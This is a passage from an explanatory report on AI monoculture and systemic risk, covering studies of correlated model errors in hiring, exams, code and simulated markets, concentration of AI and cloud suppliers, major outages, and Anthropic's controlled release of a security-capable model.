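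For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and the researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 combinations themselves. Because a rating can be wrong by any amount, they measured whether two models' ratings differed from the human ratings in the same direction. The correlation between these differences was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies.

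They also simulated 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if every firm had ranked people at random. Some of this difference is what employers want, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere.

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors in both exam datasets. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors in all three datasets, even when they came from different companies. If that is generally true, firms that each buy the best model they can find will tend to get models that make similar mistakes.

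More accurate models may not generally make more similar mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and counted how often two programs failed the same test. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. This result and the earlier one can both be right, because two programs can fail the same test with different wrong answers. Errors in an exam's answer key could also make accurate models appear to share mistakes, since they would all give the right answer and be marked wrong.

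Nogueira and colleagues still found that the programs' failures overlapped far more than independent failures would, especially on unusual inputs such as the largest number a program has to handle. When five programs voted, they achieved only 44 per cent of the improvement possible with independent failures.

### Hard questions or similar models

Kim and colleagues calculate their chance rates as if all wrong answers were equally tempting. Suppose an exam asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Hobart. If 70 per cent of the people who get it wrong say Sydney, 20 per cent say Perth and 10 per cent say Hobart, two people who had different teachers and both get it wrong will agree 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the wrong answers were equally tempting.

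Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with this problem in mind. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers. They used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together:

P(correct) = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here d is higher for easier questions, a measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method can also account for Sydney being a tempting mistake. They then subtracted these predictions from the models' actual results and checked whether the differences were still correlated.

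The correlations between models were strongly positive before accounting for question difficulty. Accounting for it removed most of the excess agreement, which became slightly negative for some pairs. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this result, since AI models can fail together just because the same questions are hard for them.

The second experiment showed why this result doesn't settle the matter. The method estimates which questions are hard from the answers of the models being studied. Suppose every pupil in a class fails the questions on the French Revolution. Their answers alone can't show whether the questions were hard or the teacher had skipped the topic. If pupils from another school found the same questions easy, that would reveal the gap in the teaching.

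Jo and colleagues first applied the method only to OpenAI's models on Helm. They found almost no correlation, though these models probably share much of their design and training. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. Similarly, the likeness among 40 closely related programs that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 didn't show up until the researchers added other kinds of programs. When all the models in a study are alike, the method can't distinguish their shared weaknesses from hard questions.

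They also proved that an analyst who allows for enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement, so statistics alone can't decide how much agreement is too much. For Helm, they could not tell whether the models were independent or all so similar that the method could not detect the similarity. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two groups, which matched who had built them better than which subjects they were good at. The researchers concluded that some monoculture exists there. The objection therefore casts doubt on the size of the effect more than on its existence.

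One way around the problem is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions that 100 people had already answered and treated a question as hard if people disagreed about it. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

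If the nine models' errors had been independent at each level of difficulty, their majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right 72 per cent of the time, barely better than the best single model. Difficulty explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the shortfall, depending on how finely Kohli measured difficulty. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. This only partly answers Jo and colleagues, because a question that people find easy may still be hard for every language model.

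### A backup for the hard cases

A hospital that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes may not care why the two make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson likewise thought that when their programs failed together, the reason didn't matter to anyone relying on them. If both models miss the same rare disease, the patient is no better off for the disease having been hard to diagnose. Backup generators at a nuclear plant have the same weakness if one flood can reach them all.

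What limits a set of backups is how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that if all the models are wrong on 5 per cent of questions, no way of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95 per cent of the time. The correlations between pairs of models don't determine this figure. Suppose that three models, X, Y and Z, face four equally common kinds of question:

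| Kind of question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y and Z | nobody |
| 2 | X | Y and Z |
| 3 | Y | X and Z |
| 4 | Z | X and Y |

In both cases, each of the three models is wrong on half the questions, and any two are wrong together on a quarter of them, so the errors of any two models are uncorrelated. But all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

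Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on a set of maths problems. On 5.2 per cent of the problems, all 67 models were wrong, compared with the 2.3 per cent that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2 per cent is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

Having one model that is right is not enough if nobody knows which one it is. In the second case above, at least one model always gets the answer, but a majority vote is wrong on three-quarters of the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a smaller gap. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

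Buying from a different company is a crude way to find a model that fails on different cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8 per cent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2 per cent. Making each model more accurate can therefore prevent more shared errors than a small reduction in correlation.

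Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 models with downloadable weights. They inferred whether each model accepted a claim from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method of inferring acceptance, that rate rose slightly.

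Choosing models by how they behave seems to work better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the writing of 38 models by compressing pairs of models' answers together, since similar text compresses better. They then used this measure to pick varied panels of five models. Majority votes by these panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by other panels of similar ability, a useful gain that still left most of the errors.

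The right fix for a shared failure depends on its cause. If two models fail because their training was similar, a model with different training might catch the mistake. If they fail because a medical scan is too blurred for anyone to read, the hospital needs a better scan or a treatment that is safe whatever the scan would have shown.

People also make the same mistakes as each other, as the 27 students did, so shared errors among AI models don't by themselves show that AI makes joint failure more likely than before. If ten banks replace their loan officers with ten different models, joint failures become more common only if the models make errors more often than the loan officers did, or if their errors coincide more often.

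Kohli offers some evidence that models' errors coincide more than people's do. Across three sets of questions, the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges, while the corresponding figures for people were between 4.0 and 5.8. But Kohli counted the majority human answer as correct, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct. Predicting loan defaults would be a fairer test, because neither loan officers nor models decide whether a borrower repays.

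## When shared mistakes harm a whole market or sector

If ten weather apps run on the same model, they will all be wrong about rain on the same day and many people will get wet, but one person getting wet doesn't affect anyone else. The harm is worse if ten investment funds use the same model and all sell the same share at once, because each sale lowers the price the others get.

Before similar behaviour can harm a whole market, three things usually have to be added to it:

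- a shared trigger, such as a news report, that makes everyone act at the same time
- actions that affect other people, as a sale affects the price
- too little time, or too little variety among the participants, for anyone to correct the mistake

Errors without a shared trigger happen on different days. When investors vary enough, some buy while others sell, which steadies the price. Stock exchanges can also halt trading to give people time to think.

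Bank runs can happen without AI, as when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Each withdrawal weakened the bank for the depositors who remained, and in a single day they asked for more than $40 billion. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested how AI agents behave in a similar position. Fifteen agents, all running on the same model, had deposits in a simulated bank and decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank could survive if enough of them stayed, but it had to sell assets at a discount to pay those who left. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77 per cent of simulations. In a similar game, where the agents had lent money to a company, 83 per cent of simulations ended in default.

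A third game, in which agents pledged money to a new project, failed only 23 per cent of the time. An agent that hesitated did little damage to the others because it could still pledge later, whereas a withdrawal from the bank left less for everyone. When depositors could form coalitions whose members had to give notice before leaving, the bank's failure rate fell to 26 per cent. These coalitions worked best when many agents joined before withdrawals sped up.

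Fu and colleagues set the finances to allow both survival and failure, so the 77 per cent is not a forecast. Every run also used copies of one model, so the results can't show whether a mixture of models would have led to a calmer outcome.

### Two employers and one better algorithm

When many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike, the resulting monoculture can do harm even without a panic. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that two employers can both hire worse staff because they switched to the same, more accurate hiring algorithm.

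Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from the same four applicants, two good and two poor. A coin toss decides which firm hires first. Both firms can use an algorithm that always ranks a good applicant first, or they can use their own recruiters, who work independently of the other firm's and rank a good applicant first only 78 per cent of the time. Both methods put the other three applicants in random order.

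If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires first always gets a good employee. The other takes the next name on the same list, who is good only one time in three. Together they hire an average of 1.33 good employees. If both use their own recruiters, the firm that hires first gets a good employee 78 per cent of the time and the other firm 59 per cent of the time, for an average of 1.37. The second firm gains more from an independent ranking than the first loses from a less accurate one.

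Each firm will choose the algorithm anyway, as its chances of getting a good employee show:

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 67% | 87% |
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 65% | 69% |

A firm is better off with the algorithm whatever its rival does. So both adopt it and get 67 per cent, when they could have had 69 per cent without it. The pair would do best if only one firm used it, which gives 1.52 good employees on average, but neither wants to be the firm without it.

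Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the general result under two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm that hires after its rival does better when the rival used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is an algorithm more accurate than they are that both firms will choose and that will leave both worse off.

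The trap can be limited to a narrow range of conditions. In the example, it exists only if recruiters rank a good applicant first between 75 and 80 per cent of the time. Below 75 per cent, the shared algorithm produces better staff overall. Above 80 per cent, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better by not using it. The theorem is a good reason not to judge a shared tool only by its accuracy for one user, but it doesn't show that shared tools usually do harm.

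### Applicants whom every firm rejects

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, were more concerned with the applicants. They introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. Their measure for individuals is:

Homogenisation = share of people whom everyone rejects / product of the separate rejection rates

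Suppose that three lenders each reject 20 per cent of the same applicants. If their decisions were independent, all three would reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of applicants. If all three in fact reject 8 per cent, the measure is 10, because that is ten times the expected rate. A value of 1 means that the rejections overlap no more than chance would predict.

Bommasani and colleagues expected that systems with shared components would fail the same people more often. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, but sharing a general-purpose model gave mixed results, depending on how developers adapted it. Training only a final layer on top of the model made outcomes more alike than retraining the whole model did. Two products built on the same model therefore won't necessarily reject the same people.

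Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that used different models to rank applicants, with each firm interviewing only its top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If all the firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants, and 75 per cent would have got no interview. Using different models therefore prevented most of this exclusion, but the share of applicants left out was still about 60 times what independent random rankings would produce.

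An applicant who misses out on an interview may still get a job, because firms with vacancies look further down their lists. Kim and colleagues also simulated 30 firms with one job each and 60 applicants, so half the applicants would go without a job whatever the firms did. Those who were hired got jobs they liked better when the firms shared one model, because an applicant at the top of every list can choose. Applying widely also mattered less. Someone who applied to all 30 firms was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. That helps applicants who don't have weeks to spend applying.

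The firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the newest models from several companies. Those models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen ones did, but their better performance made up for the reduced variety.

### The case for monoculture

Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 theorem, has since defended monoculture against many of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. With three applicants, two jobs and random rankings, each applicant has a one in three chance of ending up without a job, whether or not the firms share a ranking. A biased shared algorithm could shut out a whole group, but a group can also lose out under many different algorithms, even if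 none of them ranks it last. Bias may also be easier to find with only one algorithm to inspect.

Firms' separate rankings of job applicants may not be independent. Recruiters share prejudices, such as overrating attractive people and underrating people with foreign accents, and developers train different algorithms on overlapping data. The more alike the separate rankings are, the less a firm gains from having its own.

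They also reply that a shared ranking can include many opinions. In their simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms hired the best staff when all of them used one ranking that averaged every firm's ratings. Separate rankings did almost as well, and an ordinary shared ranking did worse. They acknowledge that collecting every firm's information may be impractical. If it meant consulting every firm's hiring managers, the algorithm would have little point.

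Hedden and Raghavan are more worried that a monoculture will stop people from trying things. Suppose everyone in a town goes to whichever of two restaurants has the higher average rating, and the better restaurant has a bad first week. Nobody goes back, so its rating never recovers. If the town had several rating sites that didn't share reviews, at least one would probably keep sending people there. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate records are more likely to identify the better option. Platforms can reduce the problem by showing people unproven options, as many already do.

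Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the harm from a monoculture is limited. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 theorem.) When firms choose hiring tools in their own interest, the people they hire are worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of tools, however many firms and tools there are. In the two-employer example, the firms get 1.33 good employees out of a possible 1.52, or 88 per cent.

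The guarantee rules out total failure, but it still allows a loss of nearly half, which would be serious. It also assumes that a ranking is more likely to put the better of any two applicants ahead than behind. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens the more rankings violate this assumption, and that the loss has no limit if they violate it badly enough. This matters for systemic risk because the most worrying shared mistakes are those in which an algorithm consistently prefers the worse option.

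Much of the disagreement comes from people having different situations in mind. The defence of monoculture is strongest where people compete for a fixed number of places. Once a firm hires someone, the next firm has to hire somebody else, so even firms with identical algorithms can't all hire the same person. Hedden and Raghavan think lending is similar, because lenders have a certain amount of money to lend. That is reasonable in normal times, but in a panic lenders can all hold on to their money, leaving more people without a loan. In a stock market, nothing forces the second seller to act differently from the first, and the fall in price may even be a reason to sell too.

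### AI traders with the same information

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied a market of this kind in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separating each trader's behaviour into two parts. The first is the response to a gap between a share's value and its price. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, buying it because of the $20 gap pushes the price towards its true value. The second part is everything else, such as a tendency to follow recent trends, and it may push the price either way. If these other tendencies are unrelated across traders, they mostly cancel out in a large market. If they are alike, adding more traders can't average them away, just as adding similar judges did little for the panels described earlier.

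Researchers first asked seven AI models how they would trade in 64 situations, then removed the part of each answer explained by the gap between price and value. The remaining parts were more alike in pairs of more capable models. The researchers measured capability with two general tests, neither about finance. Depending on the test, capability and whether the models shared a developer together explained 47 or 58 per cent of the variation in similarity between pairs, but sharing a developer made no clear difference.

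Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of similarity. Their seven models, which form only 21 overlapping pairs, are limited evidence for this conclusion. Kim and colleagues, who compared far more models, found that a shared developer mattered in their exam data. But they also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, which supports the result on capability.

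The next experiment was a simulated market for a single asset over 100 rounds. The price changed with the balance of orders:

New price = old price + δ × (amount bought − amount sold) / number of traders

The number δ is large in a thin market, where a small order can move the price a lot. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 at the two-thirds mark. Some traders bought and sold at random. The others were copies of one AI model and saw a roughly accurate estimate of the true value.

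The pricing error (the average distance between the price and the true value) fell steadily as AI traders replaced random ones. With only AI traders left, it was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively when the price was wrong. The AI traders' similarity helped here because they all had good information and acted on it.

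Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader the same eight comments about the market in each round. When the comments were vague and mixed, AI traders still priced the asset better than random traders did. In another version, the traders read in all eight comments that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and that they should use a lower figure. If the value rose to 120, a trader that believed this would value the asset at only about 92 to 96. If the price was still 100, the trader would sell when it should have bought.

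The false comments reversed the earlier result, so the pricing error now grew as the share of AI traders increased. In a market with only AI traders, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were mixed, but when they were false, only 68 per cent of Gemini's orders, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's did so.

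This is good evidence that the same shared behaviour can steady a market or disrupt it, depending on the information. The figure of five to seven times is much less general. It comes from one artificial asset, with three runs for each set of conditions, and from comments written to mislead. Random traders are also an odd comparison, because they read nothing and so can't be fooled. A market of professional investors who saw the same eight comments might have done badly too. And there were no well-informed traders to ignore the comments and buy the underpriced asset, which is how real markets often correct themselves.

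The experiments don't fully establish the claim in the paper's title that better models can create riskier systems. The test with seven models linked capability to similarity, and the simulated market linked similarity to harm when the information was false. But only three models traded in that market, too few to show that the harm grows with capability.

### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

Two investors can make the same trade because they think alike or because one copies the other. Copying is called herding when an investor ignores private information to follow the market. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) found that AI herds less than people do.

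Hansen and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve system, repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino with AI agents in place of the original 32 finance professionals. The agents traded an asset that was usually worth either 0 or 100. Each informed trader received a private signal that was right 70 per cent of the time, saw what earlier traders had done, and then chose to buy, sell or do nothing.

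Depending on the version of the experiment, the AI agents followed their own signal in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. The AI agents never herded, though the professionals had done so in only about 5 or 6 per cent of decisions. When the AI agents ignored their signal, they traded against the crowd.

The reason is that the agents mostly failed to learn from other traders. In one case the price was 62, and a model calculated that the asset was worth 70 if the model's signal was good and 30 if it was bad. But earlier traders had mostly been buying, which implied a value of 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so the model should have bought either way. When Hansen and Lee gave the agents guidance on how to maximise profit, the agents herded in 47 per cent of decisions. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance.

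The agents also made logical errors, getting the signals backwards in 25 per cent of decisions when red meant good news and green meant bad news. The four models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, are now old, and Hansen and Lee warn that later ones may behave differently.

These results don't contradict those of Ross and colleagues, because the traders in the two studies had different kinds of information. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, each trader had its own signal, so relying on it made the traders less alike. In the market with false comments, all the traders read the same comments. An AI agent that trusts its own information won't copy its neighbours, but it may still make the same trade as them if they all share a source. Hansen and Lee deliberately left the effects of shared models to other researchers.

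There is less evidence about how AI traders behave in a crisis. Nagaraj's mathematical result assumes that AI agents herd more under stress, but Nagaraj points out that no experiment has tested this. *Machine Spirits* (2026), another study of simulated asset markets, concludes that markets with AI traders could behave in many different ways, and that it is hard to know in advance whether a price bubble will form.

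### Evidence from real markets

Concern about AI monoculture in finance predates ChatGPT. In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey warned that wide use of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, could make financial firms more uniform and interconnected, and that existing regulation would probably fall short. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) quotes their conclusion that deep learning "is likely to increase systemic risks".

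Gary Gensler co-wrote the paper while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. The AI rules he proposed there in 2023 dealt with a different problem, conflicts of interest at financial firms, according to Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*.

In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also warned that generative AI could lead to herding and make markets more volatile, as Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025) reports. That November, a Federal Reserve official gave a more balanced view in a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, saying that AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability.

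Nobody appears to have traced a market disruption to similar AI models. The nearest precedent Ross and colleagues offer is the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of American shares. They attribute it to trading algorithms that followed similar rules, but these were much simpler than today's AI models. Reports blamed the falls in AI shares in autumn 2026 on investors' doubts about AI companies rather than on AI traders, so those falls are not an example either.

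In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) claims to have found early signs of the problem in data on 809 American financial institutions. A bank's profits tended to be higher when banks of similar size adopted generative AI, and Kikuchi infers that the banking system is becoming "algorithmically coupled". The evidence for this is weak. Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter if its official filings mention generative AI, but a mention reveals little about which model the bank uses or for what purpose. Profits at similar banks can also rise together for many other reasons, and the study doesn't document any failure.

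The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because firms began using these models in trading recently and a shared mistake would be hard to recognise. If twenty funds sell the same share within a minute, they may have made the same error or responded sensibly to the same news. To tell the difference, a regulator would need to know which models the funds used, what information each model had, and what it recommended.

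## What follows when a few organisations control AI

If twenty funds rent their model from one company, that company could stop working and leave them unable to trade. It could also work perfectly while its owners use it against the funds' interests. People who worry about concentrated control often treat these dangers as one, although they rest on different premises and need different remedies.

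The outage argument treats a dominant supplier as a single point of failure, meaning one whose failure stops everything that depends on it:

1. Many institutions depend on one supplier.
2. That supplier can stop, because of a fault, an attack, a bankruptcy or a government order.
3. Its users can't replace it, or manage without it, in the time they have.
4. Therefore one stoppage can harm all of them at once.

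The power argument treats the supplier as a decision-maker without adequate checks:

1. A few people decide how a widely used AI system behaves and who may use it.
2. The system does work that others can't easily do without, or that used to need many people's cooperation.
3. The people affected can't switch supplier, vote the decision-makers out or stop them in court.
4. Therefore the few can use the system for their own benefit at everyone else's expense.

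Better engineering weakens the argument about outages, but it can strengthen the argument about concentrated power, because people depend more on a reliable supplier. A bank can prepare for outages by keeping a second supplier ready, but this doesn't protect a taxpayer whose tax office uses a model that somebody has secretly instructed to favour one political party.

### How concentrated each layer is

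Chips have the fewest suppliers of any layer of the AI supply chain. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures roughly nine in ten of those chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run AI, though Google and Amazon also design their own. Most estimates for 2025 put Nvidia's share of the market at at least 80 per cent.

The market researcher Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon received 29 per cent of worldwide spending on cloud computing in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in that ranking.

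Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results. Ten equal companies score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. American authorities call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800. The three leading model companies alone contribute 2,770 (40² + 27² + 21²) to their market's score, while the three leading cloud companies contribute 1,410 to theirs.

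Authorities use this index mainly to judge mergers, and it is a poor guide to how suddenly a failure would cause harm. Chipmaking is the layer with the fewest suppliers, but if TSMC's factories closed tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep running and the shortage would build up over months. A failed cloud service can stop its customers within seconds.

Market shares also don't reveal which institutions depend on which supplier. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, looked for this in company annual reports. They used a language model to sort the passages about AI in 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. In the 1,561 reports published in 2025, Microsoft was the AI supplier that companies named most often:

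| Supplier | Reports naming it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 98 |
| Google | 47 |
| Amazon | 42 |
| OpenAI | 38 |

A further 154 reports named other suppliers, and 65 indicated that the company relied on an outside supplier without naming it. Some reports fall into several of these groups.

Only about 300 of the reports mentioned an AI supplier. Microsoft appears in about a third of those, but in only 6 per cent of all the reports. Companies that mentioned no supplier may not use AI, or may not have written about their suppliers. Some companies filed more than one version of the same report, and each version counts separately.

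Jaworski and Sutton compared the language model's labels with a human reader's and found that about a third of the passages the model had flagged as mentioning a supplier did not mention one. They could not check whether the model had picked the right supplier. The counts also don't distinguish between a company that uses Microsoft's assistant to tidy up emails and one that uses it to approve payments. Microsoft's assistant has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so some of the 98 companies may depend on OpenAI without having named it.

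The reports are more useful for tracking what boards worry about. The share that mentioned AI risks involving outside suppliers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2020 to 12.2 per cent in 2025. But 112 of the 140 reports from energy companies and 18 of the 20 from data infrastructure companies mentioned no AI risk of any kind. Energy companies also reported little use of AI, which may explain why so few mentioned its risks, but the data infrastructure companies reported plenty of use.

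### What happened when large suppliers failed

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update of 19 July 2024 after 78 minutes. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Repairs took much longer. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of its customers' systems were running again. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights.

Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. A supplier's market share is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its failure would do.

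On 20 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon's data centres in Virginia interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service. Other Amazon services that relied on the database also failed. Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but the other services needed their own repairs, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage affected Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and the British bank Lloyds, whose customers had little reason to know that they depended on Amazon's data centres in Virginia.

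Neither failure required AI to spread, but AI services fail too. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble at about the same time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error that kept some users out for about 34 minutes, and later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, which ended by 9:16 am Pacific time. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

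Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. If each service were down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and the outages were independent, all three would be down together by chance for a millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year.

The overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are a good reason to look for a common cause, but they don't prove there was one. Outages may coincide because all three services are busiest at the same hours, or because people who can't reach one service switch to the others and overload them. The companies have not identified a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the services share a dependency that outsiders can't see. Google's Gemini reported no official outage,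 as Schoon noted in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (2026). A company that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT might have had trouble with both that morning, while one that had chosen Gemini would probably have been fine.

### How quickly users can switch

Someone who drafts letters with a chatbot can switch to a rival in a minute, but a bank whose software sends a model thousands of requests an hour can switch that fast only if its staff have already connected a second model, tested it on the bank's own work and cleared it with the lawyers and the security team. A bank that starts this work when an outage begins will usually finish long after the outage ends.

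A backup model also helps only if its supplier has enough capacity. On Menlo's figures, if Anthropic's service stopped and its customers moved to the remaining suppliers, those suppliers would have to handle about two-thirds more business (40 ÷ 60). They might turn new customers away or slow down for everyone. A bank that had paid to reserve capacity would be safer, but it would be paying for a second model it wasn't using.

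Buying one model through several clouds protects a customer if one cloud fails, but not if the model is withdrawn. Anthropic, for example, sells some of its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly.

Skilled staff may take the longest to replace. If a hospital's staff still know how to write up patients' notes by hand, an AI outage means an afternoon of extra work. If the hospital has cut those jobs, or hired people who never learned the work, it may have nothing to switch to. Firms can check for this by turning the model off for a day, which is less disruptive than finding out in an emergency.

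The outages so far are strong evidence that many institutions share suppliers and that those suppliers' services can stop, but weaker evidence that users can't cope. Most services returned within hours or days, and airlines and banks stayed in business. A longer outage could do more harm, especially if it hit a service that people can't postpone using.

### Who receives a powerful model

In April 2026 Anthropic decided which organisations could use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

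An attacker with the same model could have found such flaws too. Anthropic therefore gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

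There is reasonable evidence that this helped. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure how much Mythos improved on earlier models at finding them. Once a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a repair and users have to install it.

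But the decision was also an exercise of private power. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, and a competing bank had no right to the same protection. Anthropic described no outside body to which a rejected organisation could appeal. Amazon, another partner, was one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Amazon and the other partners run much of the world's software, and an impartial committee would probably have picked many of them too, so the investment is not evidence of favouritism. However, nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the selection was fair.

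Public bodies also had to negotiate for access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to the later Mythos 5 only in September (The News International, *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing*, 2026), after five months of negotiations (BDM, *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). *Digital Disintegration*, an academic study of AI and national sovereignty, calls the leading firms "digital warlords" because they set the terms of access to advanced AI outside domestic regulation and international oversight.

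The criticism is harsh on a company that was trying to prevent cyberattacks, and the alternatives in April were not obviously better. Releasing the model to everyone would have helped attackers, and withholding it from everyone would have left the flaws in place. One can think Anthropic chose well and still object to the procedure, because a company with worse judgement, or a grudge against a particular bank, could have followed it too.

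Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body that brings together companies and governments might be best placed to run this work in the medium term. In June it added about 150 organisations after consulting the security industry and the US government, among others. In October it introduced three levels of access that security professionals could apply for. Applicants now know better what to expect, but Anthropic still sets the rules.

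### When a government overrules the company

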